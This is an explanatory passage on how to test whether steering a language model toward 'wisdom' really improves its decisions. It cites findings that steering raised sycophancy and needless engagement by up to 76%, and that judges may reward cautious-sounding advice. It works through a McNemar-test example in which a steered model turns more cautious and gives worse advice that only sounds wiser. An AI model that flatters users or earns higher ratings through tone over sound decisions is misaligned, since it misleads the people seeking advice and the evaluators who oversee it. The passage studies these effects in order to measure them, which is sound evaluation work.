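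Steering can also harm something closer to wisdom while leaving general abilities intact. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured behaviours they had not targeted. Scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2 points on average. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and keeping users talking needlessly, got worse by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views left in one model and right in another.

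Reasoning may have held up partly because Siu and colleagues discarded settings that disturbed ordinary text too much and used multiple-choice tests. The 76% and 26% figures are the worst cases, and removing refusals is an unusually drastic intervention. Even so, a test of a "wise" vector should check not only exam scores but also whether the model still does arithmetic, follows instructions, contradicts users who are wrong, and tells people when a situation is urgent.

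### Scoring advice without rewarding its tone

A claim about how steering affects advice needs a test on written advice. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but people ask for advice in their own words, and steering can affect free-text answers differently. In Raj's experiment, the settings for sycophancy also worked in free text. The settings for hallucination did not, because steering in either direction slightly raised the average hallucination rating.

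A fair test first has to extract the decision from each answer. Researchers can ask for a final line that names one option, or have a separate model read the answer and return only the option it recommends. A program can then compare that option with the answer key, without a judge. An answer without a decision should count as a failure. Raj left out 12 of 288 sets of free-text answers because at least one answer in each never ended. That is reasonable when rating tone, but someone who asks about her van and gets an endless reply has received no advice.

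Some decisions have no answer key, so a judge may be needed to score them. The judge should see the situation, the person's goal and the recommendation, such as "Take the £3,500 today", but not the reasoning or any sign of whether the answer came from a steered model.

Rating the reasoning itself is harder. Researchers could have another model rewrite every answer, steered or not, in the same plain style and at a similar length. It should remove phrases like "I hold this lightly" but keep every fact, condition and probability. For example, it should keep the condition in "Sell it today unless a second mechanic expects it to fetch more than £7,500". The rewriting model might also correct a mistake or drop a warning, so researchers should extract the decision again from each rewritten answer to check that it hasn't changed, and read a sample of the rewrites themselves.

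There is some evidence that judges reward expressions of uncertainty in advice. Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles led to more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. These features often improved ratings for expertise and safety when people asked for advice, but often made explanations harder to read without adding much information. The study doesn't separate the effect of caveats from that of length and terminology, so it can't show how much the caveats improved the ratings.

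Judges can also disagree about factual accuracy. Ji and colleagues had models from other companies rate 200 pairs of answers again. The effect of roles on depth stayed positive, but their effect on accuracy was positive with some judges and negative with others. Human raters mostly agreed with the main judge about depth, but that shows only that people and the judge recognise the same features, not that the deeper answers are right.

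### Ten more right decisions out of 400

Suppose a researcher has done all this and tests a "wise" vector on 400 new decisions. In this invented example, the model gets 240 right without steering. The vector corrects 40 of the wrong decisions but makes 30 of the right ones wrong, so the steered model gets 250 right. A judge's average rating for wisdom rises from 55 to 80.

| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
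|---|---|---|
| **Right without steering** | 210 | 30 |
| **Wrong without steering** | 40 | 120 |

The 330 decisions on which both versions were right or both were wrong say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 70. If b is the number fixed and c the number broken, then with a small adjustment called a continuity correction

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (10 − 1)² / 70 ≈ 1.16

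If the vector were as likely to break a decision as to fix one, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur about 28% of the time (p ≈ 0.28), which is far too often to claim an improvement.

The totals alone don't show this. If the vector had fixed 10 decisions and broken none, the model would also have gone from 240 to 250, but χ² would have been 8.1 and p about 0.004. Researchers should report how many decisions a vector fixed and how many it broke.

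The vector may still improve judgement. The observed gain is 2.5 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.6. That range includes both no effect and the 5-point improvement in the original claim. If the vector truly fixes 10% of decisions and breaks 7.5%, the researcher would need about 2,200 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These calculations assume that the decisions are independent. If the 400 decisions were 100 situations in four wordings each, the analysis would have to treat each situation as one unit.

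The researcher can say that the steered answers seemed much wiser to the judge, but not that the decisions improved. If the model gives the same answers every time it runs without steering, the vector changed 70 decisions, more than one in six, as well as the wording. Random vectors might have changed just as many decisions.

The researcher should also read the decisions that changed. If nearly all the 40 fixes are cases where waiting was right, and nearly all the 30 errors are cases where acting was right, the vector has mostly made the model more cautious. The researcher should then check whether the wisdom ratings for those 30 errors rose along with the rest. If they did, the steered model is replacing good advice with bad advice that sounds wiser.
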